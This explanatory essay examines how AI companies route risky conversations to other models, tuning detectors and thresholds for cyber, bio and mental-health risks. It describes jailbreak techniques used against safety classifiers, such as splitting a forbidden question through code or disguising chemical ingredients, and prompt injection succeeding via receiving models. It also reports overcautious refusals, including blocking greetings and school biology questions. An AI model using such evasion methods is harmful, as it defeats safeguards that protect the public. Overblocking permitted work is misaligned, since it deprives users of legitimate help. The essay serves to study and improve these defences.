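Anthropic chooses the receiving model based on the danger it wants to contain, so Fable 5.1 hands biology questions to Opus 5 but offensive cybersecurity to the older Opus 4.8. Data Science Dojo's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Fable 5 found software vulnerabilities and turned them into attacks in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

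Anthropic could send everything to Opus 4.8, but harmless biology questions would then get worse answers than necessary. The better choice is the most capable model that is still safe enough in the subject, and a company has to make that choice again whenever it releases a model.

A handoff triggered by mistake can worsen results even when the replacement model is well chosen. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) cites results on a set of difficult computing tasks in fields such as physics simulation and formal proofs. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, and Fable 5.1, the same underlying model with stricter safeguards, scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributed the gap to an earlier, less precise version of its cybersecurity safeguards, which had intervened on some tasks even though none of the fields involved was cybersecurity.

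Some requests have no suitable receiving model. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the internal reasoning of Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 instead of handing them to another model. It doesn't say why, but a slightly older model's reasoning would probably be valuable to a competitor too. Users can still ask Claude to explain an answer. Anthropic treats Fable differently, listing extraction attempts among the requests that may go from Fable to an Opus model.

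The reasons for choosing these receiving models are stronger than the evidence that they handle flagged requests better. Anthropic ran about 720 automated investigations of Fable 5.1 with handoffs switched on, each trying to draw out harmful behaviour. The combined system did slightly worse than the same underlying model without handoffs, because the receiving models answered some requests that the underlying model would have refused. The version without handoffs also lacked the cybersecurity checks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of handoffs. Anthropic argues that the weaker models' help is less useful to an attacker, and that scores this low mostly reflect a willingness to give slight help. That is plausible given the gap in hacking ability, but the case for these receiving models then depends on what they can't do, which a company has to measure separately for each subject.

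### When the receiving model is easier to mislead

A less capable model may also be less able to protect the user. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. The victim is usually the user, so a handoff to a less capable model that protects the public from misuse could expose an innocent user to attack.

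For the first time, Anthropic tested resistance to these attacks with handoffs active. In both of its programming tests, every successful attack on a Fable 5.1 session came through the receiving model, and in a web-browsing test most did. In a test where the model operated a computer's graphical interface, only two attacks succeeded, one through the receiving model. Fable 5.1 and the model that replaced it showed no real difference on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Even so, paddo concludes that the safety mechanism is the weakest part of the product.

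The receiving model handled most of the requests in the programming tests, but that alone doesn't explain the result. In the first test, Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. About 36 should have succeeded if it had been as easy to mislead as the receiving model.

The tests may still exaggerate the weakness, for two reasons. The receiving model faced only attacks that the detector had flagged, and those may have been harder to resist. Some of the attacks had also been developed against earlier Claude models, including Opus 4.7 in the browsing test, so they may have worked better against the closely related Opus 4.8. This is little help to users who picked Fable 5.1 and got an older model's weaknesses in the sessions where the detector intervened.

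The October version of GPT-5 Instant, which OpenAI used to take over conversations involving distress, had a related problem. According to OpenAI, when testers added known tricks to forbidden requests, it stayed within policy 85.0% of the time, compared with 97.4% for GPT-5-thinking. These requests covered many subjects besides self-harm, but a determined user would probably still have found GPT-5 Instant easier to persuade to break policy.

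A company can reduce the danger without giving up the handoff. Extra checks for hidden instructions cut successful attacks on Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters in both programming tests, and a fuller set of protections stopped every attack on it in the browsing test. The company could also choose a different receiving model. Without the extra checks, the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 resisted the programming attacks better than the other Claude models in those tests. Whether it would suit cybersecurity handoffs depends on how well it can hack, but its results suggest a model doesn't have to be a top performer to resist this kind of attack.

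### One family or several, one model or a chain

Both companies have handed conversations only to their own models. This keeps private conversations within one company and makes it easier to apply one set of policies. However, related models may share weaknesses, though using another developer's model wouldn't necessarily avoid them. For its benchmark, Gray Swan chose attacks that worked across many models. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 with its handoffs, and 9.2% of the time against the best model from another company. The Claude models had their standard safety classifiers switched on, which may have helped them, but a company would still need a good reason to hand conversations to an outside model that does worse on such tests.

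Sending all flagged conversations to one model is simple, but the scores for GPT-5.2 are a reason to use at least two for conversations involving distress, with the reasoning model handling self-harm and the fast model handling delusions. The detector would then have to tell the two risks apart, which won't always be possible because, as OpenAI notes, some users and messages show signs of more than one type of risk.

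In a chain, the receiving model can pass the conversation to another model or refuse. Anthropic's arrangement is a limited example, since Opus 4.8 may block a request that Opus 5 passes to it. The user can then edit the message, and professionals with a legitimate purpose can apply for looser safeguards. Each extra step adds delay and usually means a weaker model, so a long chain makes sense only if each model would usefully answer a good share of the requests that reach it.

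### The cost of refusing too much

OpenAI's headline scores measure whether a receiving model's answers stay within policy, not whether they help. An answer can stay within policy even if it declines to engage or surrounds one useful sentence with warnings. GPT-5.2 Instant had the highest score in the table for delusions, and OpenAI soon set out to make its fast model less cautious. In one OpenAI example, GPT-5.2 Instant answers a question about an arrow's flight only after a long preamble about what it can't help with. The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4 Thinking After GPT-5.3 Instant Update* reports that OpenAI designed the next version to cut needless refusals and moralizing. The excess caution may be unrelated to the high score, but a company that chose its receiving model by that score alone wouldn't have noticed it.

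This matters more for a receiving model than for most others because, when risk is rare, many of the conversations it gets are false alarms. Anthropic tests for the problem by counting refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. In Claude's own app, Fable 5.1 refused 0.34% of them and Sonnet 5 refused 1.54%. Both rates are low, but they don't include answers that are preachy or evasive without refusing.

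Too much caution also makes the handoff less useful for people at risk. In the earlier example, where a handoff averted 200 units of harm and the other two losses were 1 each, the threshold was about 1%. If an overcautious model raises the loss on a harmless conversation from 1 to 5, the threshold becomes 6/205, or about 2.9%. If its lectures also halve the good it does for someone in a crisis, the threshold rises to 6/105, or about 5.7%. The company should then leave many more of the risky conversations with the primary model.

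## Building the detector and setting its threshold

A threshold works only if the detector gives risky conversations higher scores than harmless ones. How well it does this depends partly on how much text it reads.

### What the detector reads

At a minimum, a detector reads the user's latest message. That is enough if the user states a plan to end their life or asks outright how to make a nerve agent, but the meaning of many messages depends on earlier ones. A question about how many painkillers come in a packet would be ordinary from a shopper, but it is alarming if the user wrote ten minutes ago that nothing matters any more.

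Reading the whole conversation solves part of this problem. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that it had trained ChatGPT to take earlier warning signs into account. In simulated long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. These figures measure ChatGPT's answers, not a detector, but they suggest that earlier messages contain much information that the last one lacks.

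Some warning signs appear only in previous conversations. Rereading all of them would take a lot of compute, so a detector could instead read short notes such as OpenAI's safety summaries. In OpenAI's evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters because one mistaken note could cause false alarms in later conversations.

Files and web pages matter most for containment, since an attacker can hide a request in them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on Anthropic's classifiers in which the attacker split a forbidden question into fragments, scattered them through computer code, and told the model to reassemble the question and answer it. A detector given only the typed message would have received little more than a request to analyse some code. But checking files probably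 also adds false alarms, because some contain alarming words for innocent reasons, as a hospital's toxicology report does.

The detector can also read the answer while the model is writing it. Anthropic's earlier system had one classifier for the user's input and another that read only the answer. Testers got past the answer classifier by telling the model to disguise what it wrote, for instance by calling chemical ingredients "food flavorings". Cunningham and colleagues replaced both with an "exchange classifier", which scores the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

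They then invited testers to look for jailbreaks, meaning ways around a model's safeguards. A jailbreak counted as serious if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Testers found 13 serious jailbreaks in about 695,000 attempts against the older design, and 2 in about 226,000 against the exchange classifier. At the older rate, they would have found about four in 226,000 attempts, so chance could easily explain the difference. The time testers needed is some further evidence that the exchange classifier is harder to break. Four jailbreaks worked on all eight questions against the older design, and they took 27 hours on average. Only one did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

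Reading the answer has a drawback for handoffs. The detector may raise the alarm only after the user has seen the first few paragraphs.

### Cheap checks on every message

Using a second language model to read everything takes a lot of extra computation. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers increased computation by 23%, according to Cunningham and colleagues, and a detector as large as the primary model could roughly double it. An activation probe needs much less. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which represent what it has read so far. A probe is a very small classifier that takes these numbers as input. The primary model has to compute them anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

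In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested how much accuracy a company gives up for this saving. They trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, to recognise conversations that could have serious real-world consequences. The training examples were artificial, but most of the test examples came from real sources, including medical notes and posts about mental health. Given one high-stakes and one low-stakes conversation chosen at random, the probe scores the high-stakes one higher more than 91% of the time. Medium-sized language models performed about as well but needed around a million times as much computation.

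When McKenzie and colleagues set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, it caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones. The best language model caught 55%. They concluded that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user, as it would in a handoff.

Some of the probe's mistakes were triggered by individual words. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency". Jokes sometimes lowered the score of a serious message, as did hiding a harmful request behind a harmless one, such as asking for a three-day plan for Barcelona and then for instructions for harassing people in the street. Adding as few as 32 training examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved it.

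Risky requests are harder to detect in long conversations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short texts did poorly on long ones. If a probe averages its scores over a long document, a single harmful passage barely changes the result. One of the team's solutions was to keep only the highest scores. Training directly on long texts would also have worked, but would have cost more than ten times as much. The new designs did little to stop attackers who adapted to them. Google has since used what the team learned to put probes into Gemini products.

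### Passing doubtful cases to a costlier classifier

A company can get most of the accuracy of a large classifier at a fraction of its cost by using two stages. A first check that costs little to run reads every message and forwards doubtful ones to the large classifier, which makes the decision. For example, the first check might forward 98% of risky messages and 10% of harmless ones, and the large classifier might flag 97% of the risky messages it receives and 1% of the harmless ones. Together they would catch about 95% of risky messages and flag 0.1% of harmless ones, while the large classifier would read only about a tenth of the traffic.

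The first stage's threshold should be low, because the second classifier never sees a message that the first one misses, while a false alarm only uses some extra computation and the user never notices it. Cunningham and colleagues chose a threshold that caught the vast majority of their known attacks and sent about 10% of all traffic to the second stage.

The low-compute check can also decide clear cases on its own, whether harmless or harmful. Kramár and colleagues gave their probe two thresholds. The system treats a request as harmless if it scores below the lower threshold and as an attack if it scores above the upper one. It asks a language model only about requests that score in between. With the language model deciding about 8% of cases, the combination made fewer errors than either part alone, though the margins of error were wide. McKenzie and colleagues got a similar result by sending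 cases with middling scores to a language model and averaging the two verdicts. Adding even a language model that was worse than the probe improved the results, because the two made different mistakes.

Anthropic's figures show how much this can save. Its latest system uses a probe for the first stage. For the 5.5% of traffic that goes further, it gives nearly equal weight to the probe's score and the score from a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The table compares four versions.

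| Anthropic system | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Share of real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers, small then large | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The last jailbreak figure comes from a single success in about 198,000 attempts, so it doesn't prove that the latest system is harder to beat than the two before it. The saving is much clearer, because using the probe cut computation to about an eighth of what the earlier two-stage version needed, with no sign of weaker detection. Part of the earlier version's own saving came from newer models and better engineering rather than from the two stages.

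The flag rate also fell, from the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original classifiers in 2025 to 0.05%. Anthropic measured the lower rate on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the flagged requests were presumably harmful, so wrongly flagged requests made up at most 0.05% of the traffic. However, these classifiers covered only the weapons subjects, and a flag led to a refusal. A company that hands flagged conversations to another model instead can accept a higher flag rate, for the same reason that a first stage can.

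A detector that scores an answer as it appears also needs a different kind of training. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, and two exchanges may start with the same harmless paragraph before one of them turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by weighting each point in the text in proportion to exp(z), where z is the probe's raw score averaged over the last 16 tokens. Points with low scores then count for almost nothing, so the probe isn't penalized for scoring the opening paragraph as harmless. A high score anywhere in a harmless exchange is penalized heavily. The averaging prevents a single odd word from triggering an alarm.

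### What a score of 0.9 means

The handoff rule requires a true probability, but a detector's raw score often isn't one. A detector is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies. A detector can rank conversations well without being calibrated. For example, halving all of a calibrated detector's scores would leave the ranking unchanged, and a company could halve its threshold to get the same hits and false alarms, but the scores would no longer match real frequencies.

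The problem often comes from the training data. Developers often train detectors on about as many risky examples as harmless ones, because a realistic mix would contain hardly any risky ones. Suppose a detector is calibrated on such an even mix and scores a message at 0.9, which means odds of 9 to 1 that the message is risky. If only 0.05% of real messages are risky, the company has to multiply those odds by the odds that any given real message is risky, 1 to 1,999. That gives odds of 9 to 1,999, or a probability of about 0.45%. In the earlier example, a handoff averted 200 units of harm and was worthwhile above a probability of about 1%, so the company should leave this message with the primary model. The raw score would have to reach about 0.95 to justify a handoff.

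This correction assumes that risky and harmless messages in real use resemble those in training, which they often don't. A company should therefore also check calibration on real conversations by having people label a sample at each score. This takes many labels because chance affects how many risky conversations a sample contains. If the detector is calibrated, about 10 of 1,000 conversations scored at 1% should be risky, but chance alone could make the number anywhere from about 4 to 16.

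Companies can set a threshold without using probabilities, as long as the detector ranks conversations well. Cunningham and colleagues set most of their thresholds at the score that flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold with the lowest weighted sum of false alarms and misses, and gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. McKenzie and colleagues' probe was imperfectly calibrated, so they sent the conversations with scores closest to the median, rather than closest to 0.5, to the second stage.

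### Why most flags are wrong when risk is rare

The most detailed public estimates of how often users are in distress come from OpenAI, which published them in October 2025. The last column of the table shows what share of flags would be correct if a detector caught 95% of the risky messages of each kind and flagged 1% of the others.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Flags that would be right |
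|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 4.5% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 2.8% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 0.9% |

The share of users is larger than the share of messages, probably because someone who sends one worrying message in a week also sends many ordinary ones. The two suicide figures also use different definitions, since the one for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. If the October share of users still held, about 1.35 million people a week were showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

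If 500 of one million messages are risky, the detector catches 475 and misses 25. It also flags 1% of the 999,500 harmless messages, which makes 9,995 false alarms. Only 475 of the 10,470 flags are right, which gives the 4.5%. If the detector flagged 0.1% of harmless messages and still caught 95% of the risky ones, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and 32% of its flags would be right.

The same arithmetic makes the base rate hard to measure. If a company counted every message the first detector flagged as risky, it would estimate the base rate at 1.05%, about 21 times the true figure. OpenAI warns that its estimates for such rare conversations can change significantly with small differences in measurement, and may change materially as its methods improve.

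Getting from 1% to 0.1% without catching fewer risky messages takes a better detector. A company that only raises the threshold on its existing detector will also miss more risky messages. The third row below assumes, for illustration, that the higher threshold reduces the share caught from 95% to 70%.

| Per million messages | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
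| Original detector, low threshold | 475 | 25 | 9,995 | 4.5% |
| Better detector | 475 | 25 | about 1,000 | 32% |
| Original detector, high threshold | 350 | 150 | about 1,000 | 26% |

Which threshold is better depends on how much harm a handoff averts, even though the high one looks much better in the last column. Suppose again that a handoff averts 200 units of harm in a risky conversation, and that switching and a slightly worse answer each do 1 unit of harm. The low threshold then has a net benefit of about 74,500 units per million messages and the high one about 67,700, so the low one is better even though each extra hit comes with about 72 extra false alarms. If a handoff averts only 20 units, the high threshold has a net benefit of about 4,700 units, while the low one does about 11,000 units more harm than good.

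A company can tolerate a detector whose flags are wrong 95% of the time if the receiving model is good and switching to it has little downside, but not if each flag leads to a refusal, a call to a parent or a review by a person.

The share of people who want help with a biological weapon is presumably far lower than the share in distress. If one message in a million asked for such help, a detector that caught 95% of those requests and flagged 0.1% of all other messages would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each request it caught. In containment, almost everyone the detector flags will therefore be harmless, whatever threshold the company picks.

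### What false alarms cost Fable 5's users

For Fable 5, which launched in June 2026, Anthropic's figure of fewer than 5% of sessions with a handoff is an average over very different users. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* told customers to expect a handoff on every topic related to biology and cybersecurity. In many of the resulting false alarms, the classifier was doing what Anthropic had trained it to do, because even harmless biology questions fell within the forbidden area.

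A small outside test found that the effect varied widely by subject. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports that Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard exam for language models, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The safeguards blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but only 11 of the 15 on virology. They blocked none on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. With 15 questions per subject, the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap between biology and philosophy is clear. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even "What is protein?" triggered a switch, though it soon stopped doing so.

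A rate per session also differs from a rate per request. Heloir Yan, in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, points out that a 5% rate is comfortable for questions and answers but has different implications for an AI agent that works alone for eight hours. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, independently of one another. A session of 50 requests then has a 4.9% chance of at least one false alarm, and a job of 500 requests has a 39% chance. But false alarms aren't independent, because a session about biology may trigger many and a session about tax none. Long jobs are still more likely to have a false alarm, and they are the jobs for which customers most want a model like Fable 5.

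Some users got a handoff before they had asked for anything. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes a bug report from a user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Nearly every session on the user's account switched to Opus 4.8 at the first message, including one in which the user had typed only "hello!". The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* identifies the user as Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling. The software company Hyrax (2026) attributes the problem to the names of connected tools and the wording of standing instructions, which the detector reads along with the message. That explanation would fit an account set up for disease research. If words in the setup trigger the detector, the user can't avoid the handoff by rephrasing the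 question.

The harm from a false alarm depends heavily on what happens next. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes tests by the evaluation company Vals AI on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5's safeguards had blocked, the pair scored 93.18%, the second-best result of any model. When Vals AI counted every blocked question as wrong, the score dropped to 55.56%, which put Fable 5 in 94th place. The same questions were flagged in both cases, so the difference of nearly 38 percentage points came from the handoff. This strongly supports handing off questions rather than refusing them when they are harmless and the receiving model can answer them.

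The benefit is smaller when the receiving model is clearly weaker at the task. On Agents' Last Exam, a test made up of long jobs, the safeguards intervened in about 35% of tasks. Fable 5 completed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, compared with 17.6% of those that went to Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so the handoff may not explain the whole gap. Averages can hide such losses. Across all of Vals AI's tests, counting blocked questions as wrong lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

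Anthropic absorbed part of the financial cost by not charging customers for most blocked requests, but users still lost the time they spent working out why their results had changed.

OpenAI had a similar problem in February 2026, when its cybersecurity checks flagged too many users of Codex. Programming is a difficult area for detectors generally. Kramár and colleagues note that harmful requests look very much like valuable work on defending computer systems, and somewhat like ordinary programming.

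### How Anthropic reduced the false alarms

Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 in June and restored it in July with a new cybersecurity classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The company accepted more false alarms in return for stronger protection.

By contrast, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August cut biology handoffs by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic rewrote the rules that define forbidden content, described harmless uses in more detail, and asked experts for comments. It then produced new training examples from those rules and retrained the classifier. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork now mostly stay with Fable 5, while those about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still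 go to the receiving model.

Anthropic explains the change in terms of a safety margin, a band of requests that are very probably harmless but that the classifier flags anyway. A company can shrink this band by raising the threshold, but the classifier will then miss more harmful requests. The company can also train a classifier that better separates harmful requests from harmless ones, so that a narrower band gives the same protection. Anthropic says it took the second approach and checked that the new classifier still generally flagged harmful and ambiguous research. The 85% figure measures only the drop in handoffs, so it doesn't show whether misses increased.

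The margin also depends on how dangerous the primary model is. Fable 5.1, released in September, is better at hacking than Fable 5, so Anthropic kept a wide margin in cybersecurity. Its safeguards still produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, perhaps partly because Anthropic now allowed everyone to search source code for vulnerabilities. They were also more likely to intervene than the safeguards of Opus 5, a less capable model. This is consistent with the threshold formula, under which the detector should intervene more readily when a handoff prevents more harm.

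Secrecy can also reduce false alarms, though it reduces trust. In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic explained that safeguards users can't see can be narrower, because attackers find them harder to probe.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes its safeguards in cybersecurity and biology as strong. By then the company had changed the classifiers at least three times, so the launch figure of under 5% of sessions is no longer a good guide to how often the current model's conversations are handed off.

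## Finding the conversations the detector misses

People complain about false alarms because they see a worse answer or a notice of the switch. When the detector misses a risky conversation, the primary model answers as usual, and often nobody learns that the conversation was risky. A company therefore has to search for misses, and it can search better if it knows what tends to cause them.

### Why a risky conversation can get a low score

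Risk often builds over many messages, none of which is alarming on its own. A user might mention losing a job and a week later ask whether life insurance always pays out. A detector that scores each message separately could rate both as harmless. The models that answer have a similar weakness. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes tests of six major models by Mpathic. The leading chatbots mostly avoided dangerous answers to prompts about suicide but struggled when the risk was subtle or unfolded over a long conversation.

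Some users deny that anything is wrong. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a simulation in which an artificial user has 60 sessions with a model and goes through a crisis after the 30th. The user later mentions the crisis but insists on being well, which tests whether the model accepts the recovery without evidence. A detector that reads only the latest session has even less information to judge by.

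Delusions may be harder to spot than despair, because the user can sound cheerful and certain. According to *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026), the AI often becomes part of the delusion, and some documented cases involve people with no psychiatric history. A detector that looks for symptoms or a diagnosis would probably miss many of these conversations.

Irrelevant details can also make a detector miss a fairly direct statement. ChatGPT Health, a health advice feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026, can show a banner with the number of a US crisis line. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it with a case about a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, using 16 variants that changed details such as the patient's race and sex. The banner appeared all 16 times. When they added normal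 laboratory results to the same case, it never appeared. The model advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in both versions, so only the alert had failed.

The study doesn't establish why. The laboratory results may have diluted the effect of the alarming sentence, much as a single harmful passage barely changed the average score of a long document in Google DeepMind's work on probes. In further tests, the banner appeared for only 4 of 14 written cases. It appeared for one of the six in which the patient was actively suicidal and had thought of a method, and appeared more reliably when the patient had not thought of one. Describing a method is a sign of more immediate danger, a senior member of the team explains in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). Fourteen cases tested at one point in time are too few to estimate a miss rate, but they show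 that a working detector can rank cases in the wrong order.

Detectors may also do worse for groups and languages that are rare in their training data. The medical news site MDedge reports on a 2021 study of two models that predict suicide after outpatient visits. One identified nearly half of the visits that preceded a suicide among White patients, but only 7% among Black, Indigenous and other patients of colour. The other identified 41% for White patients and 3% for Black patients.

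An average can hide a gap like this. If a detector catches 95% of risky conversations in English but only 10% in a language that accounts for one in twenty of them, it still catches 91% overall. Public tests offer limited help. *DistressBench* (2026), a set of simulated crisis conversations written by clinicians and crisis counsellors, assumes that the user can reach US crisis services, and its documentation warns against treating a good score as evidence of safety elsewhere. A company that serves many countries has to measure misses separately for each language with many users.

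### Distress behind an ordinary task

In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published an evaluation showing that many of the remaining failures occur when users ask for ordinary-looking help, such as with a letter or a short story. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 versions of models released from May 2024 to July 2026 and 157 artificial users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. It deliberately made many of the cases difficult, and OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about real chats to make the simulations more realistic. Automated judges scored 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

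The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. They reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. The newer models would still write fiction about suicide when details suggested the story was about the user, and a few times they helped with farewell notes to loved ones.

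In Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026), Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, said, "Models aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task." A model might urge the user to seek support and write the farewell note in the same reply. Transluce calls the creative writing a grey area, and a novelist may have good reason to ask for it.

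Transluce's results suggest which conversations a detector most needs to catch, though they don't give a miss rate for any detector because Transluce tested only models. A handoff probably helps more when a user asks for a farewell note than when a user states suicidal intent openly, if the receiving model would handle the request differently. The company has to check that it would, because many recent models share the weakness.

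The results are another reason to score a request together with the conversation around it, since a request for a goodbye letter may come from someone moving abroad. A detector built from a similar language model may well have the same blind spot, so a company shouldn't assume that adding one solves the problem.

Companies can test this by running their detectors on the transcripts Transluce has published and counting how many conversations about farewell notes score below the threshold. Because these are deliberately difficult simulated cases, the count wouldn't show how often a detector misses risky conversations in ordinary traffic. Transluce also compared the chatbot apps with the bare models that developers use and found that, apart from banners offering help, the apps were not generally safer. Any other safeguards in the apps evidently didn't make up for the models' weaknesses.

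### Flags without effective action

Sometimes the detector flags a risky conversation but the system doesn't respond usefully. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, described such a case when they sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges that the company's systems flagged 377 of Raine's messages for self-harm, including 181 that scored above 50% and 23 that scored above 90%. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, yet no safeguard ended a conversation or alerted his parents.

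These are the parents' allegations, which no court has confirmed. OpenAI has denied responsibility for the death and said in its reply to the court that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times.

If the parents' figures are right, better detection of single messages would have changed little. A company that records only whether its detector fired would count most of these messages as successes. The figures also show why judging each message separately is not enough. When risk is rare, one message that scores 60% is weak evidence, but 20 flagged messages a week from the same person are much stronger, especially if the number is rising. A company could set a second threshold for the flags a user accumulates over several weeks. This would still raise some false alarms, since someone writing a novel about suicide would accumulate flags too.

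Human review can also fail because there is too much to read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that goes through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up. An automatic handoff doesn't have to wait for a reviewer, which is one of its main advantages over an alert.

### How many deaths follow a low score

Any useful threshold leaves some risky cases below it. Research on predicting suicide gives an idea of how many, because researchers can check health records and death certificates to see what happened to people their models rated as low risk.

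*Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed such models when large US health systems were preparing to use them. The models grouped patients by risk quite well, but fewer than 1% of the patients flagged by most models went on to die by suicide, according to a summary by SMI Adviser, a resource for clinicians. That figure is low mainly because suicide is rare, and it doesn't measure how many deaths the models missed.

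*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a more recent review of 53 studies, found that the models missed 18% to 55% of the people who later died by suicide or needed hospital treatment for self-harm, rating them as low risk.

The low-risk group can account for so many deaths because it is so large. In *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, the 5% of mental health visits with the highest scores accounted for 48% of later suicide deaths. Of the patients with those scores, 0.26% died by suicide within 90 days. Per 100,000 visits, that is about 13 deaths after the 5,000 highest-scored visits and 14 after the other 95,000, where the risk per visit was about one-eighteenth as high. Slightly more than half of the deaths followed lower-scored visits even though the model was good at ranking. Given one visit that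 preceded a suicide and one that didn't, it scored the first higher about 86% of the time.

Lowering the threshold reduces misses but quickly increases the number of people flagged. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization* reports that flagging the riskiest 5% of patients would catch 34% to 45% of those who later died by suicide, depending on the period studied, and flagging the riskiest 20% would catch 79% to 91%. A hospital might be able to offer extra care to a fifth of its psychiatric patients, but a chatbot company that handed off a fifth of all conversations would be close to replacing its primary model.

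Human judgement can't easily replace a detector. In *Prediction of suicide attempts*, a study of 1,818 emergency patients, clinicians predicted suicide attempts little better than chance. A model that combined health records with patients' answers to questions did better. The half of patients it rated as lower risk accounted for only 6.4% of suicide attempts in the following month. This gives some support for having a chatbot ask a direct question when it is unsure, although a chat user may answer less openly than a patient in hospital.

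A low threshold can be worthwhile even when its predictive value is low. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* cites an economic analysis of US primary care, which found that a safety plan and phone calls were worth their cost even if only 0.07% of the flagged patients would otherwise die by suicide. For a more expensive course of therapy, the figure had to be at least 0.2%. Likewise, more wrong flags are acceptable for a handoff than for a call to someone's family.

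These percentages don't apply directly to chatbots. The clinical models forecast a death weeks or months ahead, mostly from records, whereas a detector has to recognise what a user is expressing now. That should be easier, at least when the user is open about it. But a detector can also rank conversations well and still leave half of the serious cases below its threshold, and its developers won't have death certificates to check for missed cases.

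### Why flagged conversations can't reveal the miss rate

Reviewing flagged conversations reveals the detector's precision but not its recall, because the misses are all in the traffic that nobody reviewed.

In an earlier example, a detector flagged 10,470 of a million messages, and 475 of the flags were right. The detector caught 95% of the risky messages if there were 500 in total, but 9.5% if there were 5,000. The flagged messages could be identical in both cases, so the company couldn't tell which case it was in even if it reviewed every flag perfectly.

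Retraining the detector on the conversations it flagged can make this worse. Reviewers correct the false alarms, so the detector learns to flag fewer harmless messages and its precision rises. But the training data includes none of the risky messages it missed, so it keeps missing them. A base rate estimated from the same detector's flags will also be too low if whole categories of risk never trigger it.

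### Random audits of unflagged traffic

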